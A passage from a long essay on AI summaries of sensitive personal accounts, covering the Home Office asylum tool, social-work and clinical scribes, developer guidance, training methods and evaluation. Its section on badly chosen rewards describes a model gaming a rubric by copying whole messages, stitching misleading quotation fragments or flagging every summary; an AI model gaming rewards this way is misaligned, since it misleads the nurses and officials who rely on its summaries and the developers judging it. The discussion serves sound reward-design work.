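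Illingworth notes that applicants may correct the record of their interview but not the summary of it. The Home Office could compare the summary to an official's private notes, which applicants don't normally expect to correct. But an official who takes notes on a transcript has read it, whereas a summary can reach someone who hasn't. The barristers' argument seems stronger, although it comes from an opinion commissioned by a campaign group, not a court ruling.

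The Home Office replied publicly that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials would make the decisions, as reported in Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. But the complaint is about what those officials read first, which the reply doesn't address. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence to settle the matter, because in June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the department could withhold requested material about the pilot evaluation, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

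### What the Home Office found in live use

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries produced between April and July 2026. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the British immigration law network EIN, reports that 22% failed the first assessment. Of the 56 that went to a second stage, 30 failed, or 15% of the whole sample.

| | Pilots in 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
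|---|---|---|
| What specialists checked | Every summary, before officials saw it | 203 summaries |
| Share they judged unfit | 9% | 22% at the first stage, 15% at the second |
| Signs of doubt from caseworkers | 23% of users were not fully confident | Seven error reports in about four months |

The model may not have become worse. No published evidence shows that specialists applied the same standard both times, and a sample of 203 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points.

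The marking scheme is also lenient about omissions. According to Illingworth, citing the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests, specialists score each summary on five criteria. A summary fails if they consider it useless for learning about the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, can't fail it. Suppose a man describes his political work at length and then says that soldiers tortured him. A summary that covered only the politics could pass if the specialist still found it a useful introduction, so the 22% may not include some of the most serious omissions.

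The dedicated inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in that time. If every case had a summary and 15% were unfit, there would have been about 10,500 bad ones. Even if only a tenth of the cases had a summary, there would have been more than 1,000 bad ones. Caseworkers may have spotted many of these and ignored the summaries without reporting them, so the number of reports doesn't show how many they missed. Seven reports also give the Home Office almost no information about how the tool fails.

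Open Rights Group also found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April had been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staffing or policy could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tool slows anyone down. Open Rights Group wants a suspension of the tool and an independent audit, but the Home Office has no plans for an audit.

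### How social workers check AI drafts

Social workers using AI transcription tools have an advantage over many asylum officials in catching errors, because they usually attended the meeting that the tool summarized. For a study of their experience, published in February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*). The authorities were in England and Scotland, and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organization for adult social care.

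Many social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time. Parker thinks the tools could let them spend considerably more time with the people in their care. But social workers also described serious mistakes, including the false reports of suicidal ideation mentioned earlier. When one asked for a more "person-centred" tone, the tool inserted words of its own. Because the request was about style, a social worker checking the result might look only at whether it sounded kinder.

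These examples show that social workers catch some errors, but interviews can't measure how many they miss, because people can only describe the mistakes they noticed. An invented suicide risk is also very noticeable, whereas a social worker could much more easily overlook a missing remark about who controls the money, even if they had heard it themselves.

The amount of checking varied widely. The study's fourth finding, quoted by the Probation Institute, is that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools but differ significantly over how reliable the tools are and what "human in the loop" means. When an authority promises that a social worker reviews every record, one social worker may compare the draft with the transcript while another skims it for anything odd. A manager who reads the file a year later can't tell which kind of review it received.

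The University of Oxford plans a study in which groups of GPs and patients will compare AI scribe summaries and GPs' own notes with recordings of the consultations. This should show which errors the summaries contain and whether GPs' own notes contain fewer. It won't show which errors a GP would catch at the end of a long clinic, because the groups will have the recordings and will be looking for differences.

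### Why an omission is harder to notice than a fabrication

A nurse can check an invented line such as "Patient denies suicidal thoughts" against the original. If the summary instead leaves out what the woman said about the nights, the rest may be accurate and read smoothly, so the nurse has less reason to open the original.

Finding omissions also takes longer than checking the statements in a summary. If a summary of an asylum interview contains 20 statements and an official needs 30 seconds to find and confirm each one in the transcript, checking them all takes ten minutes. To find what is missing, the official has to read the whole transcript and judge whether each unused passage matters. By the pilot's figures, reading a transcript without a summary takes over an hour, so a thorough search for omissions could use up all the time the tool saved.

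The barristers also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. An official under pressure may assume the tool has already found everything important. Officials who do read the transcript may look for the story they read in the summary and overlook details that don't fit it. Even the police witnesses described earlier, who knew what they had seen, signed statements that didn't fully match their interviews.

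Faulty framing can do harm even when many readers notice it, as in the experiment with Mr. R. Readers can't detect a gender slant like Gemma's from a single summary.

The Home Office could have measured how many flaws its officials catch. Its specialists had already found 9% of the summaries faulty, so it could have given some of those to officials in a practice exercise, with the transcripts and a normal amount of time. It would have to report fabrications and omissions separately, because officials who caught every invented fact might still miss most of what was left out.

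### Source links, lists of omissions and reading the original first

The most obvious aid is a link from each sentence of the summary to the passage it came from, which would let officials check a doubtful sentence in seconds. The Home Office's designers left these links out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some officials said their absence was why it saved them little time.

The same department's Asylum Policy Search tool answers officials' questions about conditions in other countries and points them to the policy documents it used. In a separate pilot, users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the documents accurately. But nobody planted errors to test whether the references helped users find them. Looking up a policy is also a different task from summarizing a person's account.

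Links help much less with omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. They might make things worse if an official clicks three of them, finds three accurate sentences and trusts the rest. The software could also highlight every passage in the transcript that the summary did not use. The official would then have a reason to look at the paragraph about the soldiers. In a long interview, however, the software would highlight much of the transcript, and the official would still have to decide what mattered.

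The barristers suggest an index instead of a summary. It might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as describing torture, and the official would read the applicant's own words there. An index leaves less room for slanted wording than a summary. It can still miss a paragraph, and it may miss remarks that an applicant makes indirectly. It would be more useful to someone who has read the transcript and needs to find facts again than to someone deciding whether to read it.

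A summary could also come with a list of what it left out, like the "Didn't Fit" panel that showed people which parts of their story a draft had dropped. For the woman's message, the list might be the bank card, the rent and the hearing, which a nurse could read quickly. For a 50-page transcript, the list would have to be selective, and a model that failed to recognize a passage as important could omit it from both the summary and the list. The study of the panel did not measure whether it helped a recipient notice anything.

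Reading the original first would keep the summary from shaping the reader's view of events. An official could read the transcript, write down the main facts, and then check the summary for anything missed. This loses most of the time saving, but the nurse could do it easily because the woman's message takes less than a minute to read. The Home Office evaluation included a comparison group that read transcripts without summaries, but it compared the groups' speed and the quality of their decisions, not how many facts they missed.

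The barristers recommend technical measures that make officials view the source material, and a log of each step officials take. The log would show whether an official opened the transcript, but not whether they read it carefully.

The person who gave the account is often best placed to notice an omission. An applicant will notice at once if a summary leaves out their torture, while an official would have to find it on page 38. Many applicants would need a translation and perhaps a lawyer to review the summary, and the review could delay a decision they have already waited months for. The Home Office would also have to promise not to treat a correction as a new inconsistency in the applicant's story. Without that promise, a frightened applicant might approve a bad summary to avoid looking like a liar.

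## How to train a model to summarize such accounts

When a developer changes how a model summarizes, the change affects every file the model writes, whereas a speaker's correction fixes only one. Large developers already publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contain a lot that applies to the woman's account, but neither settles how to summarize it.

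### What OpenAI and Anthropic already ask for

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address.

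Faithfulness to intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. If the woman typed "tell the clinic about my pain" and also asked that her husband not find out, a model faithful to her intent would mention his habit of reading her phone, which a model following only the quoted words might leave out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. It describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

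The Spec's new section on context comes closest to this task. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model should not use a fact merely because it has it. The model should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and ask or state its assumption when something is unclear or sensitive. It should also respect contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's privacy principle. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal a pregnancy she mentioned in another conversation.

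*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, asks Claude to avoid even white lies and to express no more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also make it clear when it has done only part of a task, so a summary that quietly skipped a passage about abuse would break the rule. The document also discourages unnecessary warnings and moralizing, which would cover the model that called a court passage "horrific". Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the honesty requirements include being non-deceptive. That rules out bad framing, which creates a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

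Both companies admit that their models don't always behave this way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind the Model Spec or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting.

### Where the guidance leaves the case open

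Claude acts for what Anthropic calls its principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. It should care about other people's wellbeing, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. Whether the woman is a principal therefore depends on whose software handles her message. If she confides in a chatbot, she is the user and the nurse is not a principal, so "Please don't let him find out I wrote this" is an instruction. If the clinic runs her message through its own summarizer, the clinic is the operator and her message is a document. Claude should treat instructions in a document as information, so it should consider her request but doesn't have to obey it.

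The clinic might tell the model to report only physical symptoms. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow restrictive instructions that have a plausible business reason, and saving the nurse's time is one. They make exceptions for instructions that would stop users from getting urgent help or cause significant harm to third parties. In the clinic's software, the nurse is the user and the woman is a third party, so mainly the second exception would apply to her. It is unclear whether omitting one ambiguous sentence about the nights counts as significant harm.

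OpenAI's values leave a similar gap. A legal aid lawyer owes loyalty to the client, while an asylum official has to decide fairly whether the applicant qualifies, so "professional norms" differ between the two roles. If an official asked for every discrepancy in an applicant's story, faithfulness to the official's intent would favor providing the list, but care for the applicant would count against providing it without a warning about how memory works. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, which may favor the official, but that doesn't determine how much weight a model should give the applicant's interests.

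The Spec is clearer when the speaker is the user and wants to delete something the nurse needs. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which a model may raise consequences the person has overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have made. This supports the earlier suggestion that the chatbot explain why the line about the nights matters but leave the choice to the woman.

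Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples for having "overdetermined answers" that teach a model little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this problem, since hardly anyone thinks colleagues need to know about a pregnancy to change restaurants. The example would be harder if the user wanted a letter asking her manager for lighter duties. OpenAI had said in March its examples often use hard prompts near an important decision boundary.

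A harder example could begin after the woman has deleted the line about the nights, with the caseworker asking the chatbot whether she mentioned any risk to herself. Saying "yes" would break her confidence, saying "no" would be a lie, and a refusal the chatbot doesn't usually give would reveal the answer. The safest reply is probably one it gives about every client: "I can only pass on what the client approved. Please ask the client directly." If she were in clear and immediate danger, the emergency rules described earlier would take priority.

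### A draft rule for the woman's account

The following rule is a proposal that nobody has tested:

> Tell the recipient what they need in order to act, and attribute it to the speaker. Keep claims, doubts and wishes as strong as the speaker made them. Quote a sentence if a paraphrase would settle something it leaves open. Don't add feelings, diagnoses or answers that aren't in the account. Flag possible danger in the speaker's own words, and note what nobody has asked about it. Pass on any limits on how the speaker can safely be contacted. The speaker decides what leaves a private conversation, and the recipient decides the length and format, but neither may make the summary misleading.

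The rule produces a different summary for each recipient:

| Recipient | Include | Leave out | "Some nights I don't see the point" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic nurse | The pain, the fainting, what the doctors said, why she stopped going, and the risk of texting her | The remark about money | Flag it above the summary |
| Caseworker | The hearing, the rent, the bank card, the risk of texting her, and the facts the office still needs | The pain and fainting, unless she may struggle to attend the hearing | Quote it and suggest asking her about it in the first safe conversation |
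| Forum moderator | A link to the post, and a warning that her husband may read any reply | Her medical and legal history | Flag it so that someone can offer help, but not as a reason to remove the post |

The last three sentences of the rule are meant to fill the gap in the companies' guidance. If the woman sends her message straight to the clinic, she has already shared all of it, so the clinic can ask for a note on her physical symptoms only. But the note would have to say that it covers nothing else and still carry the flag. Some clinics may dislike this requirement because it limits what they can tell their own software to do, but without it a nurse could read the list of symptoms and assume there was nothing more.

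### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to apply the rule is to put it in the prompt, along with a description of the recipient's job and two or three worked examples. A developer would then run the model on invented accounts and revise the prompt wherever the model failed. The model doesn't change, so a clinic can read the instructions and correct them the same day.

Earlier results suggest that instructions and worked examples will help but won't be enough. Asking models to preserve an author's voice removed only about a third of the changes van Nuenen measured, and the Mayo Clinic models scored only slightly better with worked examples. Vague instructions can also do harm. When a social worker asked for a "person-centred" tone, the tool made up wording. The instruction "Do not state a feeling unless the speaker states it" is safer than "be compassionate" because a developer can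 check whether the model followed it.

### Fine-tuning on summaries by practitioners

Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples. For this task, a developer would collect accounts from people who agree to their use, or write realistic ones. Nurses, caseworkers and moderators would each summarize the same accounts for their own work. The developer would then adjust the model's parameters so that each word of the practitioner's summary became more likely, given the account and the words before it. In symbols, training minimizes

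−Σ log p(wₜ | account, w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the word at position t.

Wang, Gao and colleagues did something similar for clinic notes in *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2025). They trained a version of Llama 2 further on medical text, fine-tuned it on notes of doctor-patient conversations, and then trained it on feedback from doctors and a stronger model. In about nine out of ten evaluations, doctors rated its notes acceptable or better for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. The researchers advise settling on a good note format first instead of letting the model choose one. Their test measured whether the notes satisfied doctors, not whether patients would recognize their own stories in them.

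A fine-tuned model copies the bad habits in its training examples, such as writing "denies" and "non-compliant", along with the good ones. Old case files would therefore make poor training data. Practitioners should instead write new summaries under the rule, and a second person should check them against the account. The formula gives every word the same weight, so it penalizes the model no more for dropping the "maybe" from "maybe I am" than for getting a trivial word wrong.

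### Preference comparisons

It is easier to choose between two summaries than to write one, so developers often train on comparisons. The model writes two summaries of the same account and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each summary a score r. A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers summary A to summary B is

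P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A if it scores one point higher, and 88% if it scores two points higher. The developer then trains the summarizer to write summaries that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Suppose raters have to choose between two notes for the nurse. The first reads smoothly:

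> She has had pelvic pain for about three years and fainted at work last month. Two doctors told her it was stress. She has felt discouraged about seeking care and would welcome further tests.

The second is longer and less elegant:

> Could you please check what she meant when she wrote, "Some nights I don't see the point"? Nobody has asked her. She has had pelvic pain for about three years, and she fainted at work last month. Two doctors told her it was stress. She writes, "I felt stupid for asking, so I stopped going." Her husband, who says she is bad with money, goes through her phone at night. She does not want him to know she wrote.

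Raters who haven't read the account would probably prefer the first note. They can't tell that it omits the phone and the line about the nights, or that she never asked for tests. Training on their choices would teach the model to write pleasant notes with gaps. Raters should read the account before they see either note, and write down what the nurse needs from it.

Combining the choices of different groups can also hide a conflict. If ten people with experience like the woman's all chose the second note and ten nurses all chose the first, the reward model would rate the notes equally good. A developer could instead train one reward model on the speakers' choices and another on the recipients'. Where the two disagreed, someone would have to decide what the summarizing model should do, which is better than settling the matter by averaging.

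### Reinforcement learning with a rubric

A rubric replaces the general question of which summary is better with a list of specific questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a checklist for each of many medical and scientific questions. Another model scored a small model's answers against these checklists, and the researchers trained the small model using the scores as rewards. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, the best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. This gain was in answering health questions, so it may not carry over to summarizing accounts.

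For this task, training would go through five steps:

1. Practitioners and people with relevant experience write a rubric for each account and recipient.
2. The model writes several summaries of the account.
3. A judge, human or machine, checks every summary against each item.
4. The developer adds up the points.
5. Training makes summaries that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

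Here is a proposed rubric for the nurse's note, with my invented weights replaced by whatever the practitioners agree on in a real project:

| Item | Points | Smooth note | Second note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the pain, the fainting and what the doctors told her | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Warns that her husband goes through her phone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Adds nothing that the account lacks | 20 | 0 | 20 |
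| Explains why she stopped going | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Flags the line about the nights in her own words | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Leaves out what the nurse does not need | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 90 |

The smooth note gets half the points because it mentions discouragement but doesn't say that she stopped going. The second note loses ten points for repeating that her husband thinks she is bad with money. If these were the only two summaries, the average score would be 62.5, and training would push the model toward the second note and away from the first.

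The result depends on the rubric containing the right items. If it lacked the items about the phone and the nights, and the judge missed the invented wish for tests, the smooth note would win by 55 points to 50. The rubric also has to follow the woman's choices. If she deleted the line about the nights from a private draft, a note should earn those 20 points for leaving the nights out without implying that she had no other concerns.

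Adding up points also lets good items make up for a terrible one. A note that did everything else right but invented a diagnosis would still score 80. A developer could give any note with a serious fabrication a score of zero, but a mistake by the judge would then change the score much more. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one score. This lets the judge treat some failures as decisive, but it makes the score harder to explain.

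### What a badly chosen reward would teach

Models in training tend to find the easiest way to earn a reward, even if the reward's designers didn't intend it. Under the rubric above, a model could copy the woman's entire message beneath a flag and score 90, the same as the second note. A word limit or a larger penalty for unneeded detail would prevent that.

If the rubric gave points for each quotation, the model might stitch fragments together:

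> She writes, "I don't see the point ... I just want someone to believe me."

A search would find both quoted fragments word for word in her message. But the note omits "some nights" and joins two separate thoughts, so the disbelief now seems to be the reason for her despair. The rubric should reward a quotation only if it is a complete sentence and a paraphrase would have made definite something she left uncertain. Limiting quotations to two or three would also remove the incentive to collect them.

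A reward for catching danger could lead to a flag on every summary. Suppose a justified flag earns 20 points and a false one costs nothing. The model then gains by flagging whenever there is any chance at all that the flag is justified. If a false flag costs c points and p is the chance that a flag is justified, flagging pays when

20p > c(1 − p), or p > c / (20 + c).

If the penalty for a false flag is 1 point, the model should flag whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%, and a 20-point penalty raises that threshold to 50%. The developer can therefore set a low penalty for notes to a nurse and a high one for notes to a moderator who might call the police. The training accounts must also include people who are sad, angry or joking about death but in no danger, or the model will never be penalized for a false flag.

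Rewarding a model for flagging everything in its summaries might also lead it to add warnings or avoid painful details elsewhere. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help on emotional topics could learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Constant flagging could teach the same lesson. Nobody appears to have tested this for summaries, but a developer could compare the model's answers to ordinary personal questions before and after the training.

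## How to test the summaries

A model can score well on the rubric used in its training and still fail on accounts it has never seen, so developers and clinics need separate tests. Automatic scores that compare a model's summary with one a person wrote are the cheapest, but they suit this task badly.

### Why a high score can hide a missing disclosure

The best-known score is ROUGE, which counts the words or sequences of words that two summaries share, as *ROUGE* (2004) explains. In its simplest version, ROUGE-1, recall is the share of the human summary's words that also appear in the model's. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the human's. A common way to combine them is

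F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a nurse wrote this 33-word summary of the woman's account for comparison:

> She has had pelvic pain for about three years and fainted at work last month. Two doctors told her it was stress. She writes that some nights she does not see the point.

ROUGE-L, the version the Mayo Clinic researchers used, scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference summary.

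| Summary | Fault | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's first two sentences, copied exactly | Omits the line about the nights | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The nurse's whole text without the word "not" | Reverses the line about the nights | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Her pelvis has hurt for roughly three years, and last month she passed out on the job. Two physicians put it down to stress. There are nights, she writes, when she doesn't see the point." | None | 0.56 | 0.47 |

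All 22 words of the first summary are in the nurse's text, so its precision is perfect, and its recall is 22/33. The formula gives the missing sentence no more weight than any other 11 words, and the only summary a clinic could safely use ranks last.

BERTScore handles paraphrase better. It uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, then matches it to the most similar word in the other text. But the words of a missing sentence can still be matched to fairly similar words elsewhere, so leaving the sentence out may lower the score very little. In an example from *Sci2Pol* (2025), a model's policy brief scored 0.864 against an expert's. Deleting half of its sections raised the score to 0.869, and the title alone still scored 0.826.

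Mixing up who said what may also barely lower a summary's score. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) uses a short invented debate about office spending. A summary that swapped the views of two opponents got a BERTScore of 0.72, and one that left out a third speaker got 0.71. A fair paraphrase got only 0.62. A summarizer that attributed the husband's opinion of the household money to his wife might therefore lose few points.

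The human summary may itself be a poor standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to check 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a general-purpose model's ROUGE-L scores correlated much more strongly with the number of the doctor's unsupported facts it reproduced (0.49) than with the number of supported ones (0.10). A fact was "unsupported" if the researchers could find no basis for it in the records the model received. A model could therefore score higher by guessing what doctors usually write, including "Patient denies suicidal thoughts."

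### A checklist of what must survive

A better test uses a checklist. People who do the recipient's job can write it the same way as the training rubric. They finish it before seeing any summary and grade each item by how much harm omitting it could do. Two reviewers then compare every summary with the checklist and the account, and count omissions and fabrications separately at each grade.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight consultations performed by actors. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Omissions made up 84% of all errors. Only 5.3% of omissions averaged 4 or higher, compared with 18.8% of invented statements, but omissions were so common that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors. The scribes often left out details such as stress at work and fears of cancer or dementia.

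Draper and colleagues also combined the ratings into a single score. An error rated w adds e^w − e points, which is about 52 for a 4 and 5 for a 2. This keeps a long list of trivial mistakes from outweighing a serious one, but nobody has shown that a 4 is about eleven times as bad as a 2. A clinic choosing a product would learn more from the number of errors at each rating.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposed a classification of errors in medical summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that study's results from 12,999 sentences as a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If 1.47% of sentences contained a fabrication and the errors fell independently, about one in four 20-sentence notes would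 contain at least one. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* counted key clinical facts instead and found that five products missed or misreported 26.3% of them. The most useful figure for a clinic is the share of summaries with at least one serious error.

The main weakness of a checklist is that experts disagree about what belongs on it. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians marked which important sentences from consultations were missing from summaries. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Written definitions seem to help raters agree on how much a fact matters. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade this without a written guide, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Two models with a guide reached 0.66, though they were a different pair and graded more facts.

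Software can draw up the list from what clinicians have included in the past. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to develop a model that predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would put in the summary. A language model then checks whether a new summary covers the 100 most likely sentences. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, this method found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on a language model to judge importance. But the prediction model learns from doctors' past habits, so if they have usually left out who controls a patient's money, it will rank that information low.

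### What zero errors in 300 summaries means

If reviewers check 300 summaries and find no serious omissions, the model may still make them. When the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% for a rate of 1% and 300 summaries. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n trials with no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Here that is 1%, so a service that summarizes 10,000 messages a year could still produce about 100 summaries with serious omissions.

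The rule applies only to summaries that could have failed. If just 30 of the 300 accounts contained a serious disclosure, the upper limit on the rate of losing one is about 10%, not 1%. Testers should therefore include many accounts like the woman's, even if they are rare in practice, and report those results separately.

### Pairs of accounts that differ in one way

To test for bias, reviewers change one thing about the speaker in an account, have the model summarize both versions, and check both summaries against the same list. Rickman found the slant in Gemma's summaries by swapping genders, and wants local authorities to test models for bias.

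Other changes are harder to make than a gender swap. A name or a direct statement can indicate race, and models may respond differently to each. A speaker of the dialect should write the dialect version, because a model might produce a caricature. For tone, "Two doctors told me it was stress" could become "Two doctors fobbed me off with stress," which adds a complaint without changing the listed facts. The test measures whether each listed fact survives in the summaries, so their wording can differ.

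Suppose reviewers follow one disclosure through each of 500 pairs:

| | Man's summary keeps it | Man's summary loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's summary keeps it | 410 | 20 |
| Woman's summary loses it | 40 | 30 |

In 440 pairs the result was the same for both, which says nothing about who fares worse. If gender made no difference, the other 60 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so:

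(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400/60 ≈ 6.7.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred tests (p ≈ 0.01), so the model probably treats the two versions differently. The p-value doesn't show the size of the difference, so a report should also state that the woman's summaries lost the disclosure 70 times (14%) and the man's 50 times (10%).

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers made 500 pairs by rewriting 50 accounts ten times each, one unusual account could produce much of the gap. Fox and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by grouping results from the same consultation before testing them. Testing for many kinds of bias also raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%.

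In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) ran a large test of this type with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background in 70 short requests, such as loan applications, in English and Dutch. When the models decided the requests directly, they tended to favor women, younger people and African Americans. The researchers then had the models summarize the requests, removed words that revealed the applicant's identity, and asked for decisions based on the summaries. The differences disappeared except for an age difference for GPT-3.5 in English, which the researchers say could be due to chance.

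They also tried to reduce bias by changing the prompt. The best version told the model to ignore demographics, described it as an expert in unbiased work and gave it steps to follow. It narrowed the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27% on average, but that result applies only to decisions. The summaries showed too little bias for a reduction to mean much, so it would be a mistake to promise a clinic that such a prompt makes them 27% fairer.

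Huijzer and Chen's finding doesn't show that other models would pass, because Gemma failed a similar test. The requests they used were also balanced arguments written by an AI, with little of the fear or self-blame in the woman's account. Both models they tested are now old.

Testers can use the same design but move a disclosure instead of changing the speaker. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarize debates in the European Parliament, and two small models often left out speakers in the middle. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change this. Summarizing each speech separately, then combining the results by theme, reduced the problem. For the woman's account, a tester could put the line about the nights first, in the middle and last, and check whether each summary includes it.

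### Whether recipients make the same decision

A summary can pass the checklist and still mislead, for example by putting the line about the nights after a long paragraph on her pain. A decision test measures how the summary affects the reader's decisions. Each nurse reads either the full account or its summary, chosen at random, and decides, as they would at work, how soon someone should see her, whether anyone should phone, and what to ask. No nurse sees both versions of the same account, because remembering one would affect their answers to the other.

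Two nurses may disagree even after reading the same text, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose two nurses choose the same urgency 80% of the time when both read the full account, and 74% of the time when one reads the summary instead. The summary then lowers agreement by about 6 percentage points, not 26. The direction of the disagreement also matters, because a summary that delays urgent care is worse than one that brings routine appointments forward.

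A small study can't measure such a loss precisely. With agreement near 80%, a study would need about 490 independent comparisons in each group to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points. If each nurse judges twenty accounts, it would need more comparisons, because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar.

Easier substitutes measure something else. *DistillNote* (2025) asked clinicians which of two summaries would be more useful for decisions, but a nurse can find a smooth summary useful without knowing what it left out. Huijzer and Chen used a model to make the decisions, and a model may not respond to a sentence as a nurse would.

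An experienced panel with plenty of time should set the best decision for each account, so that the test can show whether the summary made decisions better or worse. The decision a nurse makes from the full account isn't always the right standard, because a tired nurse may overlook the fainting in a long message but notice it in a good summary. Even when judged against the panel's decision, a nurse may choose the right urgency for the wrong reason. If the summary left out the line about the nights, a same-day call about the fainting would still count as correct, and the nurse might never ask about the nights.

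### Whether the speaker accepts the summary as fair

In the three tests above, someone other than the speaker judges the summary. In a recognition test, the speaker reads the summary, learns who will receive it, and answers four separate questions. Is anything wrong? Is anything important missing? Does it make you sound like someone else? Would you be willing for the recipient to act on it? The results are the share of speakers who accept the summary unchanged and the corrections the others make. Comparing the model's summaries with ones written by practitioners, with the authorship hidden, would show whether the model does worse than the practitioners.

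In clinical tests, patients seldom judge summaries of their own accounts. Draper and colleagues consulted a patient group about the design of their study, but doctors judged the errors and actors played the patients. An actor can spot a wrong date but can't know whether "discouraged" fairly describes how a real patient felt.

A speaker's acceptance of a summary is weak evidence that it is accurate. All the witnesses in the police study had signed their statements despite the errors in them. A speaker may accept a summary because they are tired, grateful or afraid of seeming difficult, and a summary that takes their side may please them most. The husband, for example, would probably accept a note saying that his wife overspends. To find out how carefully people read, researchers could plant an error, such as the wrong duration for the pain, in some of the summaries. They would have to tell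 participants beforehand that some summaries contain mistakes, and make sure that no planted error reached a real file.

In another version, the recipient would read the summary and say what they think the speaker wants. If the nurse answered "a referral for her pain", the woman could reply that she also wants someone to believe her. This might reveal a fault in framing that neither would notice by reading alone. But the test takes both people's time, and it could embarrass or endanger the speaker if the recipient has power over them.

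### Using an AI model as the judge

All of these tests need people, so developers often use another language model to judge the summaries. AI judges are fast and cheap, but they are worst at noticing what a summary leaves out.

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, made 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had one planted error. A judge read the transcript and scored both notes, and the researchers checked whether the flawed one scored lower. Random guessing would give 0.50. Across eight types of judge, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. When judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none could reliably tell notes with omissions from correct ones.

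Better instructions and repeated votes hardly helped. Having the software list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each was in the note, worked better. One version wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes, but caught only 36.9% of those with omissions. The best systems of late 2026 may catch more, because the original judges ran without extended reasoning to save money, and a judge based on another company's model did somewhat better.

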